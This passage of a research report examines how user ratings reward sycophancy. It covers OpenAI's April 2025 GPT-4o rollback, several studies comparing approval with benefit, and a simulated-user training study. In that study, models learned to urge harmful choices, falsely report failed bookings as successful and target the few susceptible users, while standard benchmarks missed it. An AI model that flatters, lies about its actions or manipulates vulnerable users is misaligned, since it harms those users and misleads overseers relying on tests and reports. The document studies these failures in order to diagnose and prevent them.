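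According to OpenAI's later account, the new version generally did well in offline evaluations, which test a model on prepared questions before any user sees it. The small group of users who tried it in an A/B test also seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was "slightly off", and several were concerned about its tone. They had not been asked to check for sycophancy, and none of the tests required for release measured it. OpenAI decided to release the model based on the evaluation and A/B test results, despite the testers' concerns.

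The timetable shows how quickly the problem became obvious:

| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| Thursday 24 April | OpenAI begins to release the update |
| Friday 25 April | All users have it |
| Sunday 27 April | OpenAI concludes that the behaviour is unacceptable and changes the model's standing instructions late that night |
| Monday 28 April | It starts restoring the earlier version, which takes about 24 hours |
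| Friday 2 May | It publishes its detailed account |

Besides flattering people, the new version validated doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions, according to OpenAI. Hill and Valentino-DeVries give a milder example, in which a user mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe" and ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential.

Their investigation, based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, adds details that OpenAI left out. Engineers had built many candidate versions, and the one that won the A/B test was called HH internally. Four employees said that users preferred its replies and were more likely to come back to it daily. OpenAI had come to treat the daily return rate as an important measure of success, so this was one of the figures that favoured releasing HH. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone objected that HH was too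 eager to keep conversations going and praised users too much.

### Why the test could not find the fault

An A/B test reveals a fault only if the fault lowers something the company measures. If people enjoy flattery, a more flattering assistant will get better thumbs ratings and win more side-by-side comparisons, and people may also use it more.

In an invented example, an old and a new version of a model each have 10,000 rated conversations, 500 of them about a risky business plan. The old version warns most of the users who ask about the plan, while the new one praises most of them. Sixty percent of users approve of a warning, 90% approve of praise, and 80% approve of the replies in all other conversations.

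| Result | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Warnings about a risky plan | 400 | 100 |
| Praise for a risky plan | 100 | 400 |
| Thumbs-up from users with a risky plan | 330 | 420 |
| Thumbs-up from everyone else | 7,600 | 7,600 |
| Positivity rate | 79.3% | 80.2% |

The new version withholds 300 warnings, and the company sees a gain of 0.9 percentage points. If an engineer later restored the warnings, the same test would show a loss. The company could detect the change by measuring how often the assistant warns users about risky plans, a rate that falls from 80% to 20%. Someone would have to decide in advance that warnings matter and judge the replies without asking the users who received them.

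Hill and Valentino-DeVries point out that Anthropic had developed a test for sycophancy in 2022, so the idea of testing for it was available. OpenAI was studying related problems such as emotional reliance, but had not yet made that work part of its pre-release checks.

After release, many users complained loudly about a version that the A/B test group had liked. Both results can be true because ratings do not record how strongly people feel, so an average can rise even if a minority strongly dislikes the change. People could also recognise the fault from the examples and reasons in the complaints, but not from a rate alone. Users who were sincerely pleased by the flattery had no reason to complain.

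### How much of the blame belongs to ratings

OpenAI's explanation changed within a few days. Its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said that the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and would revise its methods to give long-term satisfaction more weight. The detailed account of 2 May attributed the problem to a combination of changes that had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. It said that user ratings had probably amplified the shift, because users sometimes favour agreeable replies. It also said that the assistant's memory had made sycophancy worse in some cases, though OpenAI had no evidence of a broad effect.

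OpenAI still called the ratings "often useful", reasoning that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. This argument supports thumbs-down ratings better than thumbs-up ratings. A thumbs-down can point a developer to a failure that the user noticed, but users will seldom give one to a flattering reply they believe.

Reporters found other possible causes, including the model's standing instructions. A hacker known as Pliny the Liberator published what he said were the instructions from before and after the reversal. According to Fortune (2025), the earlier version included an instruction to adapt to the user's tone and "try to match the user's vibe". Instructions like these could encourage agreement without any further training. They would also fit OpenAI's decision to change the instructions first, although that may simply have been the quickest remedy.

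The version OpenAI restored provides stronger evidence that ratings were not the only cause. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that this version, known internally as GG, was also sycophantic. It dated from late March, so if it was already too agreeable, the reward signal added in April cannot explain the whole problem. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, said publicly that "the last couple of" updates were sycophantic. OpenAI kept GG because it did not want to lose recent gains in mathematics, science and coding.

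Another kind of user feedback may be part of the explanation. Low's *As Google Gains In AI, OpenAI Is Racing To Fend It Off* (2025) reproduces a Wall Street Journal report by Sam Schechner and colleagues on how OpenAI trained GPT-4o. People involved in the work said that ChatGPT showed users pairs of replies millions of times a day, and that the company trained the model to produce the kind users chose. Early versions trained heavily this way improved little on internal tests of science and reasoning but did far better than expected on LM Arena, the public comparison site. One person described the effect on daily use as a "wow" bump. Engineers continued with the method although some staff had warned that overusing it could make the model unsafe.

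According to these accounts, OpenAI gave users' approval too much influence, and employees told the New York Times that exchanges users had liked were given too much weight. None of the accounts isolates the effect of the thumbs ratings, which would have required OpenAI to retrain the April version without the added signal and compare the two, as Meta did by varying only the weight on hearts. The GPT-4o episode is therefore weaker evidence than Meta's trial about how ratings change a model, but better evidence about release decisions, since OpenAI acted on good test results despite a warning from its own experts.

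The harm to users is harder to establish. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT in 2025. Nine went to hospital and three died. Some doctors think that constant validation can trigger or worsen delusions. OpenAI and others say it is not yet clear how far chatbots cause such crises, or whether those people would have become ill anyway. Reports of individual cases cannot settle this, and none of them links a particular crisis to the reward signal added in April.

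### What the companies changed, and how they use ratings now

After the episode, OpenAI promised to treat problems of behaviour, including deception and personality, as reasons to stop a release, even when A/B tests look good. It also said it would add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to its experts' impressions, let volunteers try some versions early, and announce even small updates with their known limitations. Most of these measures add a judgement that does not depend on ordinary users' approval. The exception is early testing, because volunteers could like flattery as much as anyone else, though they would have more opportunity to explain their reactions.

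In August 2025 OpenAI said it had changed how it used feedback and was working on ways to measure long-term usefulness, beyond "whether you liked the answer in the moment". That month it released GPT-5, which was less agreeable. Outside psychiatrists who compared it with GPT-4o found it better at detecting mental health problems. Many users complained that GPT-5 was cold, and OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers.

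OpenAI soon faced commercial pressure in the other direction. In October, the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer version was not connecting with users, and an accompanying memo set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year. In December, according to the Wall Street Journal report that Low reproduces, Altman asked employees to improve ChatGPT through "better use of user signals" and said it should top rankings like LM Arena. OpenAI says it has adjusted its training to keep such signals from becoming too powerful and balances them with expert review and safety testing. It has not published how much weight each receives or a trial comparable to Meta's, so outsiders cannot check whether the balance is better than it was in April.

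Meta's 2026 paper *CharacterFlywheel* describes predicted user reactions as unsuitable for a direct reward but reports using them to help choose training examples. It calls their proper use in reinforcement learning an open question. These findings apply to Meta's chat characters, and its other assistants may work differently.

According to its help pages, Anthropic may use ratings to analyse how well its services work, conduct research, study users' behaviour and train its models. A conversation that a user submits through the thumbs buttons may therefore become training data. This permission does not show how much ratings influence training, or whether Anthropic uses them as a reward, as a source of examples or only to find faults.

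## Experiments comparing users' ratings with what helped them

The live trials at Meta and OpenAI measured what users liked and whether they came back, but not whether the replies helped them. Several experiments measure both what users think of an assistant and whether it helps them. Researchers randomly give people different versions of the assistant, ask their opinion of it, and then check the result in another way, such as testing whether a program now works or asking whether someone is willing to apologise.

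### Advice after a quarrel

Assistants often take the user's side. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) compared 11 models with human advisers and found that the models affirmed users' actions 49% more often. They also tested the models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and strangers vote on whether the writer was in the wrong. Voters had found the writer in the wrong in every post, but the models affirmed the writer's behaviour in 51% of cases.

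The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined that they had written one of four such posts and read a reply that either affirmed or criticised their behaviour. In the third, participants recalled a real quarrel of their own and discussed it with a model over eight rounds of live chat. The sycophantic version of the model endorsed users about as often as leading commercial assistants do. Afterwards, participants judged the quarrel and the adviser on scales from 1 to 7. The table shows how many points the sycophantic replies raised or lowered these scores.

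| Measure | Imagined quarrel, tone varied (804 people) | Imagined quarrel, stated source varied (801) | Own quarrel, live chat (800) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of the reply | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Willingness to ask this adviser again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |
| Belief that they were in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |

*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the paper, reports that participants in the live chat rated affirming responses 9% higher in quality. Their willingness to repair the relationship, which included apologising and changing their own behaviour, fell by 10%. In letters to the other person, 75% of participants who had received criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received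 affirmation.

Whether this was bad for them depends on who was at fault. In the imagined quarrels, a crowd had already judged the writer to be at fault, but in the live chat only the participant knew the facts, and some may have been right not to apologise. The experiments measured intentions straight after the conversation, so they do not show how many friendships suffered. They also had no neutral reply for comparison, so part of the difference may come from criticism making people more willing to apologise, rather than affirmation making them less willing. Cheng and colleagues found that readers often took neutral replies as approval.

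Many participants called the sycophantic models "objective", "fair" or "honest". This may explain the higher ratings, since someone who thinks an impartial model has sided with them has no reason to complain. The sycophantic replies were also less likely to mention the other person's point of view, an omission participants could easily miss.

In one of the experiments, the researchers told some participants that a person had written the reply and others that an AI had, although an AI had written all of them. Those who thought they were reading an AI's reply rated its quality 0.64 points lower and trusted it less, but the replies did not have a significantly smaller effect on what they thought about the quarrel.

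### The gap between accuracy and approval

Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, compared four versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini. They told an "objective" version to put accuracy first and keep its position unless the user gave a real reason to change it. A mildly sycophantic version began by agreeing and raised doubts gently, while a strongly sycophantic one never told users they were wrong. The default version had no extra instructions.

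Each version answered questions that often lead models to repeat common falsehoods, and then faced a user who kept pressing for a wrong answer. Separately, 200 people talked with one of the versions about three policy questions, including whether a four-day working week should become standard. They rated each conversation from 1 to 5.

| Measure | Objective | Default | Mildly sycophantic | Strongly sycophantic |
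|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers after pressure | 81.9% | 59.6% | 44.7% | 8.7% |
| Respect, compared with objective | 0 | +0.78 | +0.71 | +0.81 |
| Satisfaction, compared with objective | 0 | +0.64 | +0.47 | +0.52 |

The version that best resisted pressure earned the lowest ratings, and people also trusted it less than the default. Naveed and Fain call this the accuracy-approval gap. All four versions scored between 53% and 55% on a general knowledge test without pressure, so the instructions changed how the model handled disagreement but left its knowledge about the same.

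These results do not show that people prefer false answers, because the participants never had to choose between a pleasant assistant and a correct one. They discussed matters of opinion and never saw the accuracy test.

It is also unclear whether they disliked the objective version's manner or its disagreement. Its instructions told it to disagree, to point out flaws unasked and to skip unnecessary praise, so a low score for respect could be a reaction to either. In one of the experiments on quarrels, Cheng and colleagues varied tone separately from agreement. Affirming replies earned higher ratings for quality, while a warm, human-like style had no significant effect on those ratings. This suggests that people reward agreement itself. But the experiment compared the warm style with a neutral one, so it didn't test the effect of bluntness.

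Making the default version more sycophantic did not significantly change its ratings. The strongly sycophantic version scored 0.03 points higher for respect and 0.12 points lower for satisfaction. The default version already agreed with users' stated views 72 to 80% of the time in three tests, and its average satisfaction score of 4.41 out of 5 left little room for improvement.

Participants became less confident in their own opinion in 13.9% of discussions with the objective version and 3.6% of those with the default. This might be a benefit if they had been too sure of themselves, but it may not feel like one. Participants changed their opinions about equally often with every version.

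In a second experiment, 198 other people wrote two emails, one to a shop that had sent the wrong headphones and one to a property manager about noisy neighbours. They then revised them using feedback from one of the four versions. People with the objective version added 15 words on average, compared with 7 for the mildly sycophantic one. A language model graded the emails with no information about which version had been used, and its grades showed no significant difference in final quality.

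It is therefore unclear whether the objective assistant improved quality compared with the default. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 0.13 points worse to 0.18 points better on a scale from 0 to 5. Short complaints may leave little room for useful criticism, especially since 64% of the writers described their English as advanced.

### Bad help that gets the same rating

Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2025), in *Invisible Saboteurs*, measured ratings and results in the same task. They asked 24 undergraduates to repair two short programs that train machine-learning models. Each program contained four planted mistakes, and the students had 10 to 15 minutes per program. They repaired one with a chatbot that corrected their misconceptions and the other with a chatbot that endorsed them. The researchers varied the order and which chatbot went with which program.

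Students closed 49% of the gap between the faulty program's performance and that of a fully repaired one with the corrective chatbot, and 5% with the sycophantic one. Yet their ratings of the two chatbots for helpfulness, reliability and enjoyment did not differ significantly. Half of the students noticed no difference between the chatbots, seven described a difference related to sycophancy, and five noticed only other differences, such as formatting or depth of explanation.

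Interviews suggest why the ratings didn't reflect the failure. Some students blamed themselves, including one who thought they had done worse with the sycophantic chatbot because their questions were irrelevant or uninformed. Another student gave the corrective chatbot a low score for reliability because it had told them that their model was overfitting (fitting the training examples too closely). The chatbot was right, but users can't give a correction credit for being right unless they believe it, and this student remained unconvinced.

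The students were more likely to say that their program had improved after using the corrective chatbot, and they could check this against performance figures on the screen. Asking about the result may therefore reveal a problem that asking about the chatbot misses. The evidence for this is weak, because the students answered eight such questions and the difference would not be statistically significant after a strict correction for that number.

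The experiment had 24 participants, so finding no significant difference in ratings is weak evidence that the ratings were equal. Bo and colleagues chose the sample size to detect effects of about 0.6 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely individual scores spread). The effect on rated quality in the live chat about quarrels was about half that size, so this experiment could easily have missed a similar effect. The gap in performance may also be larger than in ordinary use, because a separate model that had seen the solutions told both chatbots which of a student's beliefs were wrong, and a normal assistant doesn't have that help.

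### Effort as a cause of low ratings

People may like a useful assistant less because it makes them work. Kewenig, Tankelevitch and colleagues (2026), in *Metacognitive Scaffolds Create Productive Friction for AI-Assisted Knowledge Work*, tested this at Microsoft Research with 297 workers in the United States. Each wrote two briefs with GPT-5.3's help, one on a four-day week for city employees and one on hybrid work for a client.

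For the first brief, 153 of the workers used an interface with planning prompts. Before producing a draft, it had them specify the message, the reader and the purpose. It then offered choices about the analysis, the structure and points to consider. The other 144 used an ordinary chat window next to a document. Everyone used the ordinary chat window for the second brief.

| Result | Planning prompts | Ordinary chat |
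|---|---|---|
| Minutes spent on the first brief | 27.8 | 16.4 |
| Minutes spent on the second brief | 10.8 | 10.6 |
| Mental load of the first brief, from 1 to 10 | 4.71 | 3.96 |
| Recalled the first topic three days later | 64.6% | 45.6% |
| Recalled the second topic three days later | 54.4% | 38.0% |

After the researchers removed the formatting, a language model graded the briefs from 1 to 4 on each of seven qualities. The planning prompts raised the average score by 0.089 points, a modest gain that was enough for a typical brief from this group to beat about 61% of the others. The same workers still led by 0.070 points on the second brief, when they no longer had the prompts.

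Human raters scored about a fifth of the briefs and found larger leads of 0.44 and 0.43 points. They saw the original formatting, so clearer headings may explain part of those leads. But the human scores make it less likely that the gain was only a quirk of the automatic grader.

The workers with planning prompts nevertheless rated the AI 0.34 points less helpful on a five-point scale and felt less in control. Kewenig and colleagues compare this to research in which students in more demanding classes learned more but gave lower ratings.

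However, the prompts took these workers more than 11 extra minutes. On the first brief alone, each tenth of a point in quality took about 13 minutes. Someone with a deadline could reasonably prefer a slightly worse brief sooner, and a low rating would then reflect a real drawback. The workers were also rating how helpful the AI was, and with planning prompts they did more of the thinking themselves, so they may have honestly judged it less helpful.

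However, the workers gave their ratings before some of the benefits had appeared. They wrote a better second brief in about the same time as the others, so across both briefs they spent about 7 extra minutes for each tenth of a point gained. The 11 minutes would be well spent if they kept planning this way for months, but the low rating might be fair if the habit faded by the next day. The experiment tested for lasting improvement only within a single session, so it cannot show how long the habit persisted.

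The extra time alone probably does not explain the better briefs. Adjusting for time left the difference almost unchanged, although that adjustment is hard to interpret because the prompts themselves caused people to take longer. A cleaner test would include another group that spends 28 minutes with the ordinary chat.

The evidence on memory is weaker. Only 159 people came back for the test. They had to say what each brief had been about, and answers that mixed up the order of the two topics still counted as correct. The adjusted odds of recalling the first topic were about five times as high with planning prompts, but the confidence interval runs from 1.2 to 21. This supports some benefit for memory, but it doesn't show how large the benefit was or whether people understood their work better.

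A developer who relied on the helpfulness ratings would remove the planning prompts. Given the choice, users might avoid them too. While writing the second brief, 40% of the workers copied much of the task's wording into the chat instead of explaining what they wanted, even though the researchers offered bonuses for the best work.

### Ratings over a month

A rating given after one conversation may also fail to predict how the person will feel later. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) followed 2,028 British adults who talked to an AI for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

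The researchers altered the AI with a steering vector, a list of numbers that they added to or subtracted from the model's internal calculations. Adding it made the model behave more like a companion, with jokes, claims of feelings and signs of personal interest. Subtracting it made the model more formal and distant. Each participant used a model with the vector set to one of five strengths throughout. The table compares the companion-like versions with the formal ones, and all scales run from 0 to 100 except the one for emotional health.

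| Measure | Difference for companion-like versions |
|---|---|
| Engaging, after the first conversation | +11 points |
| Engaging, after the twentieth conversation | +4 points |
| Helpful, average over the month | +0.2 points, not significant |
| Sadness when conversations ended | +6.0 points |
| Intention to seek AI companionship in future | +5.8 points |
| Emotional health after the month | 0.00 standard deviations |

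People gradually found the companion-like versions less engaging and the formal ones more engaging. Kirk and colleagues conclude that short-term preferences, which developers typically use for training, overestimate how much people will like companion-like behaviour in the long run. The companion-like versions were still ahead at the end of the month, so the early ratings ranked the two correctly for that period. If the trend continued at the same rate, their lead would disappear after about 11 more conversations, but the trial ended too soon to test this.

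Participants grew more attached to the AI even as they enjoyed it less. Each week they felt sadder about conversations ending, especially with the companion-like versions. About 23% of participants wanted the AI more over time while liking it less. For every 23 people who used a companion-like version instead of a formal one, about one extra person showed this pattern. An assistant could therefore look successful on retention while its users enjoyed it less.

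The companion-like versions had no measurable effect on emotional or social health, and the confidence interval for emotional health rules out an average effect larger than 0.05 standard deviations in either direction. The trial is good evidence that early appeal does not predict an improvement in wellbeing, at least among ordinary adults who have short daily conversations. It is weaker evidence about people who are already in distress or who talk to a chatbot for hours.

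*People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial with 2,302 people in Britain. Of those who spent 20 minutes discussing their health, career or relationships with GPT-4o, 75% later said they had followed its advice. According to Popular Science's *Stop asking AI for life advice*, the rate was 60% for severe problems and high-stakes recommendations, and the researchers asked about wellbeing straight after the conversation and again two weeks later. The advice had no significant long-term effect on wellbeing compared with casual conversations.

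Following advice takes more commitment than clicking a thumbs-up, yet even following it was not associated with a lasting gain. But one conversation may not be enough to change someone's general wellbeing, and a general measure could miss specific benefits, such as an early visit to a doctor. People also do not follow advice blindly. *Tailored to you* (2026) reports an experiment in which few people adopted an AI's moral advice when it gave bad reasons.

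Several researchers worked on both the month-long trial and the trial of advice, most of them from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. No independent group has yet repeated either trial.

### Why a survey scale is not a thumb

All of these experiments used survey questions, and none collected thumbs-up or thumbs-down clicks. A click does not record how strongly someone liked a reply, so the same difference in opinion can produce a large or small difference in clicks.

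The live chat about quarrels shows how much this matters. Sycophantic replies scored 0.46 points higher for quality, and the confidence interval implies a standard deviation of about 1.4 points if the two groups were equal in size. Suppose the scores follow a bell curve, everyone rates, and all users give a thumbs-up to any reply they score above the same threshold. The table shows the results for three thresholds. The last column uses the training formula from the carpenter's letter, with λ at 0.1.

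| Critical replies with a thumbs-up | Sycophantic replies with a thumbs-up | Training multiplies the odds of sycophancy by |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 63% | 3.6 |
| 80% | 88% | 2.2 |
| 95% | 98% | 1.3 |

Sycophancy gains in every row, but by very different amounts. If users give a thumbs-up to almost anything acceptable, their ratings won't show most of the difference in opinion.

Selection bias could widen or narrow the gap further, because paid participants answer every question, while most users never click.

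Surveys also ask about something specific. In the month-long trial, participants rated companion-like versions as more engaging but not more helpful. The students who repaired programs gave different answers about their results than about the chatbot. Because a thumbs-up or thumbs-down doesn't answer a specific question, a developer cannot know which of these answers it resembles.

The experiments can therefore show what people approve of and whether it helps them, but they cannot predict how many thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings a particular reply would get. The higher positivity rates in Claude's flagged conversations suggest that users' actual ratings can favour risky replies too, though they cannot show cause and effect.

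### Where the results agree and where they clash

The version with the better measured outcome did not receive higher ratings for helpfulness, quality or satisfaction in any of these experiments. This does not mean ratings are usually wrong, because the researchers deliberately chose situations where they expected approval and benefit to differ, such as quarrels and students' misconceptions. When someone asks for a recipe or a translation, the answer they like best may well be the one that helps them most. None of the experiments measured how often approval and benefit differ in ordinary use.

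The results seem to conflict on whether people like sycophancy. It raised ratings in the experiments on quarrels, but strongly sycophantic versions did no better than the default in the policy discussions, and students in the programming task rated their two chatbots about equally. The choice of comparison may explain this. In the live chat about quarrels, the sycophantic model behaved like a commercial assistant and was compared with an openly critical one. In the policy discussions, people also approved of the critical version less than the default. In the programming task, the corrective chatbot was close to an ordinary assistant, because the researchers had added instructions only to the sycophantic one.

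These results suggest that users rate an assistant lower when it is more critical than usual, but not much higher when it is even more agreeable. The month-long trial found a similar limit, since moderately companion-like versions were more popular than the most companion-like ones. If this pattern holds, ratings discourage developers from reducing sycophancy more than they encourage them to increase it.

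The sycophantic GPT-4o update did well in OpenAI's A/B test, which is a reason for caution about that conclusion. The policy discussions had only about 50 people per version, too few to detect a small preference for extra flattery. A company that tests on many thousands of users could detect such a preference and train on it.

The studies also had mixed results on whether a more demanding assistant improves people's writing. Planning prompts led to better briefs, but critical feedback did not lead to measurably better emails. The planning prompts made people think about their purpose before the AI wrote anything, whereas the feedback came after they had written a simple draft. The email experiment was also less likely to detect a small gain. Effort can lower a rating whether or not it improves the writing, so a low rating does not show whether the effort was worthwhile.

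| Study | Comparison | What people said | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues, 2,405 people | Affirming or critical advice about a quarrel | Affirming advice was better and more trustworthy | They became less willing to repair the relationship |
| Naveed and Fain, 200 people in discussions and 198 writing emails | Objective, default or sycophantic assistant | The objective one was less respectful and less satisfying | It resisted pressure best in a separate test; email quality did not differ |
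| Bo and colleagues, 24 students | Corrective or sycophantic help with programming | No significant difference in helpfulness, reliability or enjoyment | Programs improved by 49% with corrective help and 5% with sycophantic help |
| Kewenig and colleagues, 297 workers | Planning prompts or ordinary chat | The AI with planning prompts was less helpful | Briefs were better and recall was higher, but the first brief took 11 minutes longer |
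| Kirk and colleagues, 2,028 adults over four weeks | Companion-like or formal AI | The companion was more engaging, but its lead shrank by 62%; helpfulness was equal | Attachment grew, with no gain in emotional or social health |
| Luettgau and colleagues, 2,302 adults | Personal advice or casual conversation | 75% said they had followed the advice | No significant long-term change in wellbeing |

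## Training on simulated users who can be manipulated

The experiments with people compared versions of an assistant that researchers had set up in advance, so the results could not show what an assistant would learn from people's approval. Williams and colleagues tested this in 2024 with simulated users, because repeatedly retraining a chatbot on real people's reactions would have been expensive and, with vulnerable people, ethically doubtful. Their models were small and are now old. The study is an early demonstration that training on users' approval can teach a model to manipulate them, but it does not estimate how often this happens.

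### The training loop

The assistant was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a Meta model with 8 billion parameters that had already gone through safety training. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote about 130,000 opening situations, and no training run used the same one twice. Each round of the loop had four steps:

1. The assistant talks with many simulated users for one or two turns.
2. A language model puts itself in each user's place and rates the replies from 1 to 10.
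3. The best-rated sixteenth of the conversations get a thumbs-up and the worst-rated sixteenth a thumbs-down. The rest get no label.
4. Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO) trains the assistant on the labelled conversations, and the new version starts the next round.

The researchers ranked conversations because language models were very bad at giving only occasional thumbs ratings when asked to. The resulting labels are probably cleaner than real ones, because a conversation got a thumbs-up only if it ranked first out of sixteen, whereas real users also click out of habit, by mistake or to say goodbye.

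KTO works with r, the logarithm of how much more probable the model now makes a reply than it did before the training. In the simplest version of the objective that Ethayarajh and colleagues derived, each labelled reply then gets a value between 0 and 1:

value with a thumbs-up = σ(β(r − z))

value with a thumbs-down = σ(β(z − r))

Here σ(t) = 1/(1 + exp(−t)) is the S-shaped curve, z is the reference point for the model's general drift, and β controls how soon the curve flattens. Training minimises the average of 1 − value. Suppose each of a reply's 200 tokens has become about 5% more likely, so that r is about 10, while z is 2 and β is 0.1, the setting Williams and colleagues used. The value is 0.69 if the reply has a thumbs-up and 0.31 if it has a thumbs-down. Training raises the value by making a reply with a thumbs-up more likely and a reply with a thumbs-down less likely.

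To calculate the reference point z, KTO pairs each prompt with a reply to another prompt and measures how much more likely the model now is to produce these mismatched replies. If the model made all cheerful text more likely, z would rise along with r and the value would not improve. The model therefore has to learn what distinguishes the replies that got a thumbs-up. This is useful if the labels are sound, but dangerous if users reward the wrong thing.

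KTO also works with unbalanced data, which matters because users rarely give equal numbers of thumbs-up and thumbs-down. In one test, Ethayarajh and colleagues discarded 90% of the good examples and gave the rest about 13 times the weight, and KTO still did better than a leading method that trains on pairs.

Williams and colleagues do not attribute their results to KTO, since a simpler method that only imitated the best-rated conversations led to similar behaviour, though more slowly and less reliably.

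### Four kinds of conversation

The researchers chose four settings in which they expected ratings to mislead:

| Setting | The user's situation | What the assistant learned to do | Why users approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy-like talk | Wants to do something harmful, such as gambling or stealing | Encourage it | They wanted validation |
| Political questions | Reveals an opinion while asking a question | Agree, however extreme the opinion | They wanted validation |
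| Advice on risky choices | Is unsure whether to try something dangerous | Play down the danger | The harm had not yet appeared |
| Bookings | Wants a ticket, table or room, but the booking tool fails | Claim success or discourage the booking | They could not see the failure |

Before this training, the assistant behaved well except in some conversations about risky choices and in its tendency to agree with users about politics. Harmful behaviour emerged within a few rounds and grew more extreme. This surprised the researchers, because this training can only reinforce replies the assistant happens to write, and the assistant's safety training made harmful ones less likely.

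In one therapy-like conversation, a chef who had given up heroin was nervous about a food critic's visit and asked about taking a little. The trained assistant called it "a great idea". In a political conversation, a user asked whether violence is sometimes necessary, and the assistant said it is and praised Stalin's results.

The advice setting shows the effect of short-sightedness. A simulated transplant patient asked about skipping one dose of anti-rejection medicine, and the trained assistant told the patient to trust their gut. The patient skipped the dose, reported feeling free, and had no reason to rate the assistant badly. The researchers had arranged for harmful choices to turn out pleasantly within the conversation, which they acknowledge is unrealistic, though a real patient might also feel fine that evening.

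In the booking setting, the booking tool failed every time, and the error message told the assistant not to give false information. After training, the assistant still told a user that it had reserved a restaurant table for an anniversary. At other times it questioned whether the user should book at all, or carried on as if nothing had gone wrong. A tool that always fails is also unrealistic, but the users' approval is realistic. Carroll points out in *Targeted Manipulation & Deception* that any user can be misled this way, because nobody can check the claim at that moment. The result therefore requires partial observability but not gullible users.

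Some of the faults spread. The assistant trained only on risky choices also learned to claim consistently that failed bookings had succeeded.

### When only 2% of users are susceptible

Most people who ask for help with an addiction do not want encouragement to relapse, so the researchers repeated the therapy-like setting with two kinds of users. Susceptible users approved of validation, while the others preferred compassionate replies that set limits. The assistant received notes on each user, as if it remembered earlier conversations. The notes described susceptible users as gullible or dependent on the chatbot, and the others as independent.

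Even when only 2% of users were susceptible to manipulation, the assistant learned to encourage their harmful plans while behaving properly with nearly everyone else. It treated the susceptible users almost as badly as when they made up a larger share. For example, the researchers gave it two sets of notes on a restaurant owner who had shouted at his staff and his wife. When the notes described him as independent, the assistant praised him for recognising the harm and offered to explore the causes. When the notes described him as easily led, it said that his staff and family were weak and that he should assert his dominance.

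An example shows why a small group can be enough. Suppose 98 of 100 users rate an honest reply 8 and a validating reply 3, while the two susceptible users rate the honest reply 5 and the validating reply 9.

| The assistant gives ... | Average rating |
|---|---|
| everyone the honest reply | 7.94 |
| everyone the validating reply | 3.12 |
| only the susceptible users the validating reply | 8.02 |

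Training favours the last policy because it has the highest average. The developer would see an improvement of only 0.08 points. If an employee then read 50 randomly chosen conversations, there would be a 36% chance that none of them involved a susceptible user.

Ethayarajh and colleagues prove that when people disagree about two replies to the same prompt, KTO shifts the model towards the majority's choice, at least if it weights good and bad labels equally. This does not prevent targeting, because the notes make the two groups' conversations different prompts.

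The assistant needs some way to tell susceptible users from others. With the ratings in the example, validation earns a higher expected rating only if the assistant is at least 56% sure that a user is susceptible. Williams and colleagues tried other cues, this time with half of the users susceptible. When they removed the notes but left clear signs in the user's message, the assistant learned the harmful behaviour faster than before. When the signs were subtle, it struggled after one message but not after two. When both groups began with identical messages, it could tell them apart only by their later replies. It then behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with susceptible users and 20% of those with others.

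In another version, the notes differed only in the user's favourite colour, which was red for susceptible users and blue for the rest. The assistant learned this faster than it had learned to target users described as gullible, perhaps because the word "gullible" had at first made it more careful. Removing obviously sensitive traits from an assistant's memory would therefore not prevent this targeting if harmless details also predict who is susceptible. But these tests do not show whether an assistant could learn to identify a 2% minority from such faint or ambiguous signs.

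### Why standard tests looked fine

The researchers tested their trained assistants on three public tests, where lower scores are better. One measures how much a user's suggested answer changes the assistant's accuracy on quiz questions. Another measures whether the assistant's comments on a poem, argument or solution change when the user says they like the work or wrote it. The third measures how often at least one of 25 attempts to complete a sentence is toxic.

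| Assistant | Sycophancy in answers | Sycophancy in comments | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training on ratings | 0.14 | 0.31 | 0.12 |
| Therapy-like talk, all users susceptible | 0.21 | 0.31 | 0.18 |
| Therapy-like talk, 2% susceptible | 0.13 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Therapy-like talk, with added safety training | 0.06 | 0.24 | 0.04 |
| Bookings | 0.14 | 0.31 | 0.12 |
| Political questions | 0.23 | 0.29 | 0.15 |
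| Risky choices | 0.11 | 0.21 | 0.10 |

The assistant that targeted 2% of users scored slightly better on the tests than the original, and the one that lied about bookings matched the original's scores exactly. The tests contain no failed bookings and no notes about gullible users, so they never create the conditions for the harmful behaviour.

A developer could add such notes to the test prompts. Discussing their post about the study, the researchers guessed that this would make the scores much worse. They also thought a company could afford to periodically run tests with each user's stored notes, though the tests would probably miss some of the harm.

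Reading the assistant's reasoning would help only partly. When the researchers asked it to reason before replying, it occasionally wrote that it wanted to keep the user coming back. More often it argued that the harmful advice was good for the user, even though its training had never included written reasoning.

### Added safety training and filtering

One of the two remedies the researchers tried was mixing standard safety examples into the training data, up to three quarters of the total. This slightly reduced the harm in some settings, but not in therapy-like conversations. There the assistant still encouraged harmful plans even though it scored better than the original on all three tests, so a developer relying on the tests would have been falsely reassured.

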